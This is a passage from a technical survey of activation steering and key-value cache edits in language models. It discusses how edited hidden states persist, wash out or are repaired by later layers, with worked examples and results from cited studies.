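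The argument is weaker for a whole layer. All the heads receive the same vector, and Zhu and Zhu construct a case with two heads where each has a suitable vector but no single vector suits both. Their steering experiments use vectors averaged over many prompts, which only partly align with the vectors the proof requires. The proof therefore makes a lasting effect through the edited state plausible, but it doesn't show that this effect produced the steered responses.

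### Trading positions against strength

A strong edit at one position can sometimes replace a weaker edit at many. Suppose an experimenter adds $\lambda r$ at every position in a set $S$, where $r$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ the strength. Zhu and Zhu ask what strength $\beta$ would give a later token roughly the same input if the experimenter edited only position $j$. Write $a_i$ for the attention weight on position $i$ before any edit. Their rule is

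$$\beta^* = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j}$$

To see why, hold the attention weights fixed. Each edited position then adds to the head's output in proportion to its attention weight times the strength of the edit. Take illustrative values of $\lambda = 0.1$, a total attention of 0.32 on the edited positions and 0.04 on the single one. The many weak edits contribute $0.1 \times 0.32 = 0.032$ of the vector's value. The single edit contributes $0.04\beta$, so it needs a strength of

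$$\beta^* = 0.1 \times \frac{0.32}{0.04} = 0.8$$

If all the edited positions had equal attention, $\beta^*$ would simply be $\lambda$ times their number, here eight.

The rule requires the reading token to have the same hidden state in both cases, and every earlier position to have the same hidden state before the edit. In an actual response, full steering changes the words, the later hidden states and the queries computed from them. It also adds the vector directly to the state from which the model picks its next word. The rule leaves out this direct effect because it compares only an attention head's output.

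Attention weights change as well, since the vector alters keys as well as values. Let $c$ be the amount by which adding $r$ once raises a position's attention score. The attention on each edited position is multiplied by $e^{\lambda c}$ or $e^{\beta c}$ before the weights are scaled to sum to one again. With $c = 0.5$, the many weak edits raise their total attention only from 0.32 to 0.331, but the single strong edit raises its own from 0.04 to about 0.059. The contributions become 0.033 and 0.047, so the single edit now delivers about 40 per cent more than intended. Zhu and Zhu bound the resulting difference between the two outputs by

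$$\frac{|c|}{4}\Big[d_{\text{val}}\big(|\lambda| + |\beta|\big) + \big(\lambda^2 + \beta^2\big)\,\lVert W_V r\rVert\Big]$$

where $d_{\text{val}}$ is the largest distance between any two values before the edit and $W_V r$ is the change in value from adding $r$ once. The bound grows with the square of $\beta$, so it is loosest when the single position has little attention and needs a large edit.

They tested the rule in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 100 harmful requests, comparing edits at 128 positions with $\lambda = 0.1$ to an edit at one position. Of the strengths they tried for the single edit, $\beta^*$ gave the smallest average error in attention output. They don't use the rule to choose strengths for steering, because matching full steering perfectly might also reproduce its damage to the model's general ability.

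The right strength also differs from one later token to the next. If attention on the last prompt token fell from 0.04 to 0.01 as the response grew, while the total stayed at 0.32, $\beta^*$ would rise from 0.8 to 3.2. A one-time edit of fixed strength can therefore match full steering for at most some of the later tokens.

The earlier caution about strong edits in the toy rhyme model also applies here, because the edited position in the example normally gets only 4 per cent of the attention.

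### How much steering a model tolerates

How strongly a model can be steered depends on which tokens the vector is added to. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* also measured the limit for steering at every prompt token and for steering at every generated token. The limits below, for Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B, are the multiples of the steering vector at which most responses began to turn into nonsense.

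| Where the vector is added | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt token | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| Every generated token | 50 | 80 |
| Every prompt and generated token | 3 | 3 |

Gemma tolerated an edit 10 times as strong at the last prompt token alone as across the whole prompt, and Llama tolerated one 16 times as strong. The matching rule predicts a difference in this direction, because a weak edit at many positions adds up to as much as a strong edit at one.

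The two middle rows are more surprising, because steering every generated token was no more damaging than steering the last prompt token at the same strength. Repeated edits during generation therefore can't be the only reason full steering harms a model, and editing the prompt's tokens may matter more. But the responses in this experiment stopped after 32 tokens, and the judge checked only for corrupted text. A model could write 32 fluent tokens and still reason badly over several hundred. Zhu and Zhu allowed up to 1,024 tokens for each exam question, which gave repeated edits much more time to do harm.

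The limits are also averages over prompts that respond differently. Prompts with similar differences between their original and target states didn't tend to need similar strengths for the vector to take effect (correlation −0.034). A single strength will therefore be too strong for some prompts and too weak for others.

Xu et al. (2026) found that stronger control predictably reduced usefulness across steering methods. They attribute most of the loss to edits that push hidden states outside the region where the model can write valid text. If so, one strong edit may push a single state far outside that region while later states stay close to normal. The harm would then depend on how much later tokens draw on the damaged state.

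Another way to limit the damage is to design the vector for a short edit from the start. In *Training Prompt-only Steering Vectors in a Principled Manner* (May 2026), Bao and colleagues train vectors for edits to a few prompt tokens instead of taking the difference between two averages. They reason that the edit should be just large enough to bring in the concept without corrupting the model's general knowledge and reasoning. Because the edit is restricted to the prompt, the computation it adds also doesn't grow with the length of the response. The approach draws on earlier methods that learn an edit to the prompt's representations, such as prefix tuning and representation fine-tuning.

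Trained vectors are less useful as evidence about how models plan than average differences between two kinds of prompt, which at least reflect states the model produces by itself. Training searches for any state that leads to the desired output, and it may find one that no ordinary prompt would create. If steering with that state works, it shows that later computation can use it, much as Claude could use an injected "green".

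### Editing the cache directly

Editing a hidden state changes what later tokens receive when they attend to that position. It also changes the input to the remaining layers at that position, which can directly change the next word. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko et al., 2025) isolates the first effect by editing the key-value cache after the model has processed the prompt. No layer processes the saved keys and values again, so the edit can affect the output only when later tokens attend to that position.

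They used the method to make small models reason step by step. Each pair of prompts contained worked examples, which in one version included the reasoning and in the other gave only the answers. The researchers subtracted the keys at the final token of one version from those of the other and averaged over all pairs, then did the same for the values. For a new prompt, they filled the cache as usual and changed one position in every layer:

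$$K^* = K + c^k S^k, \qquad V^* = V + c^v S^v$$

$S^k$ and $S^v$ are the average differences, and $c^k$ and $c^v$ set the strength. The method also adds a neutral token, such as a newline, to the end of the prompt, so that the model's first word comes from that token's position, which can attend to the edited position.

When the models always picked their most likely word, this single edit raised accuracy above the unsteered baseline in 20 of 24 combinations of six small models and four sets of questions. It also beat ordinary activation steering, which continues throughout the response, in 19 of them. The gains were mostly small. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 74.3 to 79.3 per cent on science questions but fell from 68.5 to 67.2 per cent on grade-school maths. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 66.2 to 73.6 per cent on harder maths problems.

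Response length is a better measure of whether the edit lasted than accuracy, which is indirect. The edit increased the 3-billion-parameter model's average response from 160 to 285 tokens, while the usual instruction to think step by step increased it to 181. All six models wrote more after the edit than after the instruction. The first words could still explain the longer responses, since a model that begins with a numbered step is likely to continue with more steps.

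The researchers also tried to transfer five styles of reasoning to a model with 360 million parameters, using 20 questions per style. Responses matched the intended style in 95 per cent of cases for both numbered steps and chains of cause and effect, and in 90 per cent for analogies. All the analogical responses opened with "Just like". The method did worse with two less common formats, matching 35 per cent of the time for a strategy followed by its execution and 15 per cent for deductions annotated in brackets.

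When steered toward bracketed deductions, most responses began with a word or phrase in square brackets, as intended, but continued without the rest of the structure. Belitsky and colleagues suspect that this format was rare in the model's training data. If later tokens had kept reading the full style from the edited position, the structure should have lasted beyond the opening. The result is easier to explain if the edit mainly influenced the first few words and the style continued only where those words made it likely. However, an edit that was too weak could produce the same failures, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

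In tests on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the best $c^v$ was about 6, or six times the average difference between the two kinds of prompt, while the best $c^k$ was only 0.3. As with Prefix Steering, the model responded to a signal much larger than the one its own prompts create.

### A stored state or the first few words

If later tokens derived a property only from the unedited parts of the prompt, the effect of steering should fade soon after the steering stopped, because those parts still point to the original behaviour. A lasting effect therefore needs another source. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the edit may alter a persistent internal state that governs the rest of the response, or that the generated words may carry the effect by becoming context for later ones. They say that their behavioural experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities.

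The toy model shows why both hypotheses predict the same output. In it, +1 stands for helping with a request and −1 for refusing it. The request has a weight of $a = 0.3$, the last prompt token $b = 0.1$ and the text already written $c = 0.6$. Before the model has written anything, the score is $0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4$, so it starts to help. Steering the last prompt token at four times the natural difference changes its value from +1 to −7, which lowers the score to $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$. The model then starts to refuse, so the text it has written counts as −1.

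Now suppose later tokens stop reading the edited position. The score is still $0.3 - 0.6 = -0.3$, and the refusal continues because of the text already written. If instead the text has no weight and every later token keeps reading the edited position, the score stays at −0.4 and the refusal continues because of the edit. Someone who sees only the response can't tell the two cases apart.

In a third route between these two, the model could copy the property from the edited position into the hidden states of the first generated tokens, then read it from there when generating later ones. The words themselves might look entirely ordinary. This would be a form of storage, but the plan would no longer be at the position the experimenter edited.

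The tasks differ in how much the text already written shows about the rest of the response. Refusals are recognizable from the first word, as are analogies that begin with "Just like", so the text explanation needs few assumptions for them. In the plain-answer task, the solution to a maths problem may give little indication of how its last line will look. If the reasoning contains no hint of the format, the text term stays near zero until the end, and an internal state has to carry the format. Of these tasks, this one offers the best case for a stored state, but the evidence depends on whether the reasoning hints at the format, which has not been measured.

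Experimenters could test this case by steering the last prompt token, letting the model write its reasoning, and restoring the original keys and values at that position just before the final line. If the model then boxed its answer, the final line must have depended on the edited position. If it kept the plain format, either the text of the reasoning or the hidden states of the tokens in between would be carrying the effect. Recomputing those states from the text without the edit would show which, because any remaining effect would have to come from the text.

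## Changing an early choice while the later text stays fixed

The lasting effect of Zhu and Zhu's one-token steering could have come from the edited state or from the first few words. An experimenter can separate these explanations by changing an early choice and keeping the words after it the same. With those words fixed, any remaining effect must come through attention, either to the changed position or to the hidden states of the words in between.

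Fixing the later text also prevents random sampling from causing differences between runs. Models usually sample their words, so two runs from the same prompt soon diverge even without an edit, and the model is then continuing two different texts. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) avoids this by feeding the model a known correct answer one token at a time. It measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions with and without an edit to an earlier reasoning step, averaged over the answer's tokens.

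The model wrote the fixed words under the original choice, so they may favour it. In the toy model, keeping the original line was enough to cancel an edit to the newline. An effect that persists despite the fixed words is therefore strong evidence of a route through hidden states, but a missing effect doesn't rule out that route, because the words may have outweighed it.

### Swapping the first word of a solution

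Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Opening*, applied this design to the length of a model's reasoning. They used three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by training on the larger model's reasoning. On grade-school maths questions, more than 92 per cent of these models' solutions open with one of four words. "Okay" and "Alright" tend to begin long solutions, and "To" and "First" short ones. The same difference appears when the researchers force the opening word, so the word influences the length.

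They then took solutions the models had already written, replaced only the first word, kept up to 199 of the following tokens, and let the models finish. One solution by the 7-billion-parameter model starts "Okay, so I need to figure out" and works out how many goldfish a shop sold. The edited version starts "First, so I need to figure out". From the 200th token, the original solution ran for another 659 tokens and went back over its calculation several times. The edited one finished in 224 tokens with the same correct answer.

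The table gives the averages for grade-school maths with 199 tokens kept. In cells with two numbers, the first is for "To" or "Okay" as the new word and the second is for "First" or "Alright".

| Model | Swap | Tokens left, no swap | Tokens left, after swap | Accuracy, no swap (%) | Accuracy, after swap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Long to short | 1,461 | 419 / 525 | 88.6 | 86.3 / 86.9 |
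| Qwen 7B | Long to short | 1,019 | 483 / 347 | 94.8 | 93.7 / 94.5 |
| Llama 8B | Long to short | 1,348 | 683 / 666 | 89.0 | 86.6 / 85.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B | Short to long | 48 | 510 / 496 | 74.1 | 75.4 / 77.4 |
| Qwen 7B | Short to long | 43 | 75 / 62 | 82.8 | 83.0 / 82.4 |
| Llama 8B | Short to long | 47 | 235 / 194 | 54.5 | 56.3 / 55.4 |

Disruption from odd sentences such as "First, so I need to figure out" is unlikely to explain why solutions became shorter after one word and longer after another. The models also still solved most of the problems they had solved before.

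The short-to-long rows include fewer cases because most solutions that open with "To" or "First" end before the 200th token. Only 165 of the 500 questions remained for the smallest model, and their solutions were nearly finished. The rise from 48 to about 500 tokens may come from many longer answers or from a few very long ones, and the averages don't show which.

The first word has less influence as more of the original text stays in place. Changing the opening to "To" cut the smallest model's remaining reasoning to 17 per cent of its usual length with 49 tokens kept, and to 29 per cent with 199 kept. On a set of harder maths problems, the figures were 39 and 59 per cent. In the toy model's terms, the text term grows as the solution takes shape, but the first word still has an effect after 199 tokens. Changing the opening had much less effect on coding problems, where the shortened solutions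 were 87 to 95 per cent of their usual length.

These results rule out the explanation that "Okay" lengthens a solution only by leading to wordier early text, but they leave open whether the position of "Okay" stores anything about length. Swapping a word changes the activations at its position from the lowest layer up, so it has the same weakness as a low-layer edit to the rhyme word. At later tokens, the model may read a tendency towards long solutions from that position, or it may read only the word and derive the tendency each time. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models learned during training to associate certain expressions with longer texts, which would be compatible with either.

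### Where the first word matters

To find out when the first word has its effect, Liu and colleagues compared the model's next-token predictions under "First" and "Okay" at every position of the same text. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $p$ and $q$ are the two predictions and $m$ is their average, it is

$$J = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, m)$$

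Across the models and both sets of maths problems, the 10 per cent of positions with the highest divergence held 69 to 82 per cent of the total divergence. These positions were more common early in a solution but also occurred late in it. Positions with higher divergence also tended to give the first word more attention. The correlation within a solution averaged 0.32 to 0.40 and stayed positive after the researchers controlled for position.

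A few such positions can greatly change the length of a solution. Suppose that at the end of each check the model either begins another one or finishes, and that it begins another with probability 0.9 after "Okay" and 0.6 after "First". The divergence at that position is only about 0.06 (using natural logarithms), but the expected number of further checks is $0.9/0.1 = 9$ after "Okay" and $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$ after "First". In the middle of an equation, the next token might have a probability of 0.99 after one word and 0.98 after the other, a divergence below 0.001. Solutions can therefore differ in length without the model having a target length, because a different probability of stopping at the end of each check is enough.

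An effect concentrated at a few tokens is weak evidence that the model goes back to the first word specifically at those points. Most tokens in a worked solution are nearly certain, so almost any change to the context would mainly affect the few positions where more than one token is plausible.

Blocking attention is a more direct test. As the model wrote, Liu and colleagues ran it with each of the two first words, and wherever the runs diverged by more than a threshold, they stopped the current token from attending to the first word in every layer and head. This cut the difference in length between "First" and "Okay" solutions by 51 to 96 per cent on the maths problems, while affecting 1 to 23 per cent of positions. Blocking at every third position affected more of the text but reduced the difference less. On one question about a pair of siblings' ages, the 7-billion-parameter model used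 125 tokens after "First" and 1,030 after "Okay". With blocking, it used 178 and 168.

The gap often narrowed because the short solutions grew, rather than because the long ones shrank. On logic puzzles, blocking about 3 per cent of positions in the smallest model reduced the gap from 1,388 tokens to 454, mostly because solutions after "First" grew from 291 tokens to 980. The remaining gap may come from positions below the threshold, or from the states of other tokens that already contained information from the first word. Results on coding problems were mixed, and blocking every third position worked better in two of the three models.

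Blocking every third position tests whether the choice of positions matters, but not whether the first word does. Sensitive positions are the ones where the model could continue in either of two ways, so disturbing the computation there might move both kinds of solution towards a middling length, no matter which token is blocked. Blocking attention to a different early word at the same positions would test this.

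In a second intervention, Liu and colleagues kept the first word and all attention unchanged. At the sensitive positions, they sampled the next token from the predictions the model would have made after the other first word. Solutions that began with "First" became 3.7 to 7.9 times as long, and those that began with "Okay" became 53 to 90 per cent shorter. Replacing fewer than 10 per cent of the predictions was enough to produce the lengthening. Each replaced token becomes part of the text, so this result shows that a few choices can redirect a solution, whatever made the model initially favour one direction.

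All three models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so a link between "Okay" and long reasoning could be a pattern they picked up from it. Liu and colleagues say that other model families still need testing.

### Scoring steered answers twice

Hidden-state edits seem to behave differently in a test by Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*. Vitenko used a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one translates a hidden state into a written explanation and the other translates an explanation back into a hidden state. In one solution by Qwen3 1.7B, Vitenko found 35 paragraph breaks followed by expressions of self-doubt, such as "Wait" or "But". The explanation at each break ended with a prediction of what would come next. Vitenko replaced that prediction with one in which the solution continues, turned both versions back into hidden states, and averaged the differences into a single steering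 vector.

Adding the vector at paragraph breaks shortened the model's answers to grade-school maths questions by 45.8 per cent and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. A single weak edit also had at least a local effect. When applied just before the model would have written "Wait", it lowered the share of continuations that began with doubt from 96.5 to 74.2 per cent, while a random vector of the same length lowered it only to 94.1 per cent.

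In an earlier version of the test, Vitenko steered at every paragraph break and checked whether the effect faded. Without steering, between 16 and 47 per cent of paragraphs began with doubt, depending on their place in the answer. Steering removed 99 to 100 per cent of this doubt in every stretch up to the 50th paragraph, and the random vector barely changed it. Like any persistent edit, steering renewed at each break can't show whether the effect of a single edit lasts. The test mainly shows that repeated edits don't build up enough to make the text break down.

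To measure what the earlier edits contribute, Vitenko took 789 steered answers to hard questions, totalling 1.93 million tokens, and ran each through the model twice on the same tokens. One run repeated the edits at the same places and the other left them out. About 1 per cent of the tokens come right after a steered break, where the edit acts directly on the prediction. There, the edit changed the probability of the written token by a median factor of 793. The edits can affect the other tokens only through the cache. For those tokens, the median ratio between the probabilities in the two runs was 1.00, and 99.1 per cent of the ratios lay between 0.8 and 1.2.

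So the edits have a large effect on the next token and almost none on the rest of the paragraph. The factor of 793 also suggests that the text alone doesn't keep the model from doubting. By the later breaks, the model has read many paragraphs that express no doubt, yet without the edits it gives the next steered token a tiny probability. Some of these tokens may be improbable for other reasons, though, since strong steering on competition problems made the model switch into Chinese in 37 per cent of its attempts.

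In ordinary answers, 96.2 per cent of the paragraphs that Vitenko counts as doubt open with one of eight words, such as "Wait" or "Maybe". The first word of a paragraph comes right after a break, so the re-scoring puts it in the group of tokens that the newest edit affects directly. The re-scoring therefore can't show whether older edits in the cache also make doubt less likely. A third run could settle this by leaving out only the newest edit at each break and scoring the first word of the next paragraph.

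### When later tokens do use an edited state

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, found that edited states can influence a much later choice with every visible word unchanged. In their experiment, a model goes through 12 turns in which it describes its experience of two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", six times each. Nobody steers it while it writes. The researchers then feed the conversation through the model again to rebuild the cache, and during the turns about one of the zones they add a vector that separates texts about pleasant states from texts about unpleasant ones. They switch the vector off and ask the model which zone it would like to continue in. The measure is the difference in log probability between the two names,

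$$m = \log p_S - \log p_U$$

where $S$ is the zone with the edited turns and $U$ the other one. Subtracting the value of $m$ for an unedited cache leaves the effect of the hidden states alone.

In OLMo 2 32B, this effect grew steadily with the strength of the edit and followed the vector's sign. Random vectors of the same length had much smaller effects, centred near zero. The effect was robust in five of seven models. Asking which zone the model would rather avoid reversed the effect, so the edit didn't simply make the model more likely to write one name.

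They also had the model write its descriptions under steering, then compared its choice using the original cache with its choice after reprocessing the same words without steering. The words alone moved the choice, and the edited states moved it further. Applying the opposite vector while rebuilding the cache could reverse the preference when the written descriptions favoured the steered zone. In the toy model's terms, both the stored state and the text have weight, and a strong enough edit to the stored state can outweigh the text.

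This result doesn't show that the model stored a plan, because a zone's pleasantness isn't something the model is going to write. The edit also covers whole passages rather than a single position. But the result does show that a later token can use a changed internal state at earlier tokens even when their text stays the same, which Vitenko's test alone might lead one to doubt.

### The property, the edit or the measure

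The first-word study and the steering study both concern how long a model keeps checking its work. Solutions that begin with "Okay" are longer largely because the model rechecks its result repeatedly, and Vitenko's vector suppresses the words that begin these rechecks. Since both changes affect the same behaviour, that behaviour is unlikely to explain why later tokens respond to one change but hardly at all to the other.

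The edits differ much more. A different first word changes the keys and values at its position in every layer, and in the training text such words go with a style of reasoning, so some attention heads may well attend to them. Vitenko's vector enters at layer 20 of 28, so later tokens could read it only in about the last quarter of the network. It also comes from replacing a prediction of the next piece of text, and that prediction is of little use to later tokens once the model has written the piece. Berg and Kaiser's vector represents a general quality of a passage, and their question requires the model to retrieve that quality. An edited state probably has a lasting effect only if a later token needs the kind of information it holds.

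The measures also differ. Vitenko gives every token equal weight, which can hide an effect concentrated in a few choices. The 0.9 per cent of tokens outside the band number about 17,000, or 22 per answer, which is roughly the number of steered breaks. If most of them were words at which the model chose between finishing and continuing, they could affect length considerably.

Still, differences in counting can't account for the whole difference. In Liu and colleagues' blocking runs on maths problems, the divergence exceeded 0.05 at between 4 and 23 per cent of positions. The example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 has a divergence of about 0.05, and both of its outcomes would fall outside Vitenko's band. So changing the first word noticeably alters predictions at many more positions than editing the cache does, and the kind of edit is the likelier reason. The models also differ, and nobody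 has made both changes in the same model.

### The missing experiment for a planned rhyme

Neither study edits a plan for particular words. An experiment that did so for a rhyme would start with a first line ending in "-ight" and two versions of the second line, each missing its last word, one written to rhyme with "-ight" and the other with "-ain". The experimenter would run each version twice, once with the newline's state unchanged and once with it replaced by the state from an "-ain" couplet, and score the last word each time. The toy model predicts these results.

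| Model | "-ight" line, newline unedited | "-ight" line, newline edited | "-ain" line, newline unedited | "-ain" line, newline edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored at the newline | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Recomputed from the rhyme word | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Carried by the text | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Newline 0.4, text 0.6 | +1 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −1 |

Half the drop from the first column to the second gives the weight $b$ of the newline, and half the drop from the first to the third gives the weight $c$ of the text. In the last row, $b$ is 0.4 and $c$ is 0.6. A single edit with free wording couldn't give both weights.

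Existing results fill parts of the table, but for different models. Hanna and Ameisen's test, in which Qwen3 mostly returned to the original rhyme once they switched the steering off, belongs in the third column. Maar and colleagues' mid-line comparisons in Gemma 2 9B are a version of the second. After "Soaring above", the model favored the original continuation by a logit difference of 14.5, and editing the newline made it favor the new one by 3.39. After "Echoing whispers of legends, though the", the same edit changed a difference of 4.94 for the original into 0.93 for the new one, so the newline can still matter six words into a line written for another rhyme. The experiment needs all four conditions on the same couplets, scored at the last word.

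To find out whether the words in between pass the new rhyme along, the experimenter can build a cache that takes the newline's keys and values from the edited run and those of the second line's words from the unedited run. If the rhyme still changes, the last token gets the new rhyme directly from the newline. If it changes only when the second line's keys and values also come from the edited run, the words in between pass it along.

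Including second lines that suggest neither rhyme would also help. Maar and colleagues' fill-in test could identify such lines. The text term for them is close to zero, so the newline only has to outweigh the rhyme word. Researchers who study whether models resist steering compare matched prefixes for a similar reason, as the next section describes.

For length, the experiment would keep "Okay" and the 199 tokens after it, and replace only the hidden state at "Okay" with the one the model computes for "First". It would repeat this at each layer and measure how much reasoning follows. A swap in the lowest layers should shorten the solution, because it amounts to changing the word. If swaps in the middle layers also shortened it, the model would be using more than the word's identity from that position, and a stored tendency towards long solutions would become a serious possibility. If only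 swaps in the lowest layers worked, the model would more likely be using the word's identity and recomputing its effect on length at each point where the solution could stop.

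## How models undo edits, within one pass and over later tokens

When an edit fails to change an ending, the edited position may not matter, or the model may have used the edited state and then compensated for the change. The toy model can't show compensation because its weights stay the same under any edit. In a real transformer, later computation can respond to an edit, so a position that matters in ordinary runs can look irrelevant when edited.

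An edit's effect can disappear in three ways. In self-repair, later layers of the same forward pass change their output and offset the edit. In wash-out, the edited state stays in the cache, but new tokens draw less and less on it as unedited text accumulates. In fresh derivation, the model works out the original goal again from the prompt at a later position, which is recomputation as defined at the start. All three produce the same couplet, so the output alone doesn't show which one occurred.

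### Telling them apart

Self-repair appears in the first prediction after the edit, before the model has generated any new tokens. To detect it, an experimenter runs the edit once normally and once with every later component frozen at its output from the unedited run. If the edit has a larger effect in the frozen run, the later components were offsetting it.

An edit washes out only as new tokens are added. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 20 tokens, one edited token supplies 5 per cent of what the head reads. After 80 more tokens, it supplies 1 per cent. A head that attends to a single position doesn't dilute it in this way. The two rhyme heads in Gemma 2 9B keep attending to the end of the first line, so a rhyme shouldn't wash out through them. In Vitenko's steered answers, older edits hardly affected later tokens. This looks like wash-out, though the later tokens may never have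 read the edits.

Fresh derivation depends on the prompt tokens that set the goal. If later tokens can't attend to them, the original goal shouldn't return.

| Test | Self-repair | Wash-out | Fresh derivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the very next prediction | Effect already reduced | Full effect | Full effect, unless this position also rereads the prompt |
| Freeze later layers at their unedited outputs | Effect grows at once | No change at the next token | No change at the next token |
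| Repeat the edit at every new token | Each pass offsets it again | Effect persists | The prompt keeps pulling against the edit |
| Block later attention to the prompt tokens that set the goal | Effect still reduced | Effect still fades | Original goal doesn't return |

These tests can't always distinguish self-repair from fresh derivation, because a head in a later layer may repair an edit by rereading the rhyme word, doing both at once.

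### Repair by later layers

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much a layer's own output raises the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer's output from a different prompt replaces its original output.

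For most layers and prompts, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, since removing a layer also disturbs the layers that build on it. In one example, removing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more than usual. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, lowered it less once the layer that had raised it was gone.

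At middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the lost contribution explained 92 per cent of the variation in the response. The repair was incomplete at every layer past the 13th.

McGrath and colleagues reduce the mechanism to a small equation. A component normally outputs $x = u$, where $u$ comes from the input, and the final output is

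$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

If $f$ is zero whenever $x = u$ and equals $u$ otherwise, the output is $u$ whether or not the component works. Removing $x$ therefore doesn't change the output, even though $x$ supplies all of it in the intact network. The same thing would happen in a couplet if the model, at later tokens, normally read a plan stored at the newline and used the rhyme word only when that plan was missing.

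Earlier researchers had suggested that dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, causes models to develop backups. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't explain its repairs.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single attention heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. They define

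$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, then the rest of the model has supplied $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

In several model families, the model made up for some of the loss when many of the later-layer heads were removed, but the repair was noisy. For the same head, the model might restore almost nothing on one token and more than the whole loss on another, in which case removing the head improved the prediction.

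Part of the repair comes from simple arithmetic. Before producing its logits, a transformer divides the final hidden state by a factor $S$ that is proportional to the state's size. Removing a head usually makes the state smaller, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller too, and everything left in the state counts for more:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

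For example, if a logit is 15, a head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$. The 2 per cent change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution, even though no other component has responded. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling restores roughly 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, and they advise treating the figure as a rough guide. The distortion is worst when experimenters replace a head's output with zeros, so they recommend avoiding that or freezing the scaling factor.

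Another part of the recovery comes from some neurons in the last MLP layer that counteract whatever earlier heads have promoted, and do so less when a head is removed. In Llama 7B, the most active of these neurons restored at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases examined. Different neurons did this on different prompts, which makes the effect hard to predict or switch off.

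Rushing and Nanda also discuss a more speculative cause, in which an early component writes into the residual stream that a task remains to be done. The first head able to do the task would do it and mark it as finished. If an experimenter disabled that head, the mark would never appear, and a later head would do the task instead. In GPT-2, some heads that copy a name into the answer have backups in later layers, which start copying when they receive the input that the main heads normally receive. But heads that perform very basic operations, such as attending to the previous token, don't seem to have such backups, so the idea may not explain every case.

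The feature in Gemma 2 9B that seems to show a rhyme is still due might serve as such a signal. If a later head responded to it by rereading the rhyme word, the model would still get the word by another route when the usual one was blocked. Nobody has tested whether a later head does this.

### When an edit falls into another basin

Later layers can offset edits that add something new, as most edits to a planned rhyme do, as well as removals like those in McGrath's and Rushing's experiments. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) mapped how the layers of four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters process a hidden state after it has been changed.

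They start from a hidden state $x$ and draw a circle through it, centred on the origin, in a chosen direction $u$:

$$\gamma(\theta) = \lVert x \rVert\,(u\sin\theta + \hat{x}\cos\theta)$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is $x$ scaled to length one. Every point on the circle has the same length as $x$, and the angle $\theta$ measures how far the state has moved. The researchers pass the circle through one or more layers and measure how quickly the output changes with $\theta$. Where it changes slowly, the layers squeeze neighbouring states together, so a small edit shrinks, and where it changes quickly, they pull neighbouring states apart. A basin is a region of slow change between two regions of fast change.

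Hidden states from real text sat in basins, or regions of slow change, and change was fastest about 90 degrees away. On a circle through two real states, a ridge of fast change separated them. Artificial states with the same average and spread as real ones also sat in a basin, but pairs of them shared it, with no ridge in between. Ridge height distinguished real pairs from artificial pairs with a score of 0.94 to 0.996 across three models, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Artificial states inserted at one layer also behaved more like real ones as they passed through the next layers.

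This correction doesn't require a prompt. In several experiments the researchers kept only the token and a start-of-text marker, and the models still treated the region around real states differently. Keeping the full context gave similar results. The researchers attribute most of the correction to the MLP layers, which can't read other positions, so this kind of repair is separate from fresh derivation.

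On this account, later layers return the state to its original basin if an edit stops short of the ridge, but draw it towards the neighbouring basin if the edit crosses the ridge. An edit that is much too strong can overshoot that basin too. The output should therefore change abruptly as the strength of an edit grows.

They tested this on refusal in Llama 3 8B Instruct. At many tokens, the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests has two basins, one for compliant answers and one for refusals. When they asked why the sky is blue and moved the first response token's state into the refusal basin, the model refused, and most later states also lay in that basin. They show this for example prompts and don't report how often it works. The later states were also computed from text that already contained a refusal, so the text alone could have put them in the refusal basin, as it could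 have after Zhu and Zhu's one-token edits.

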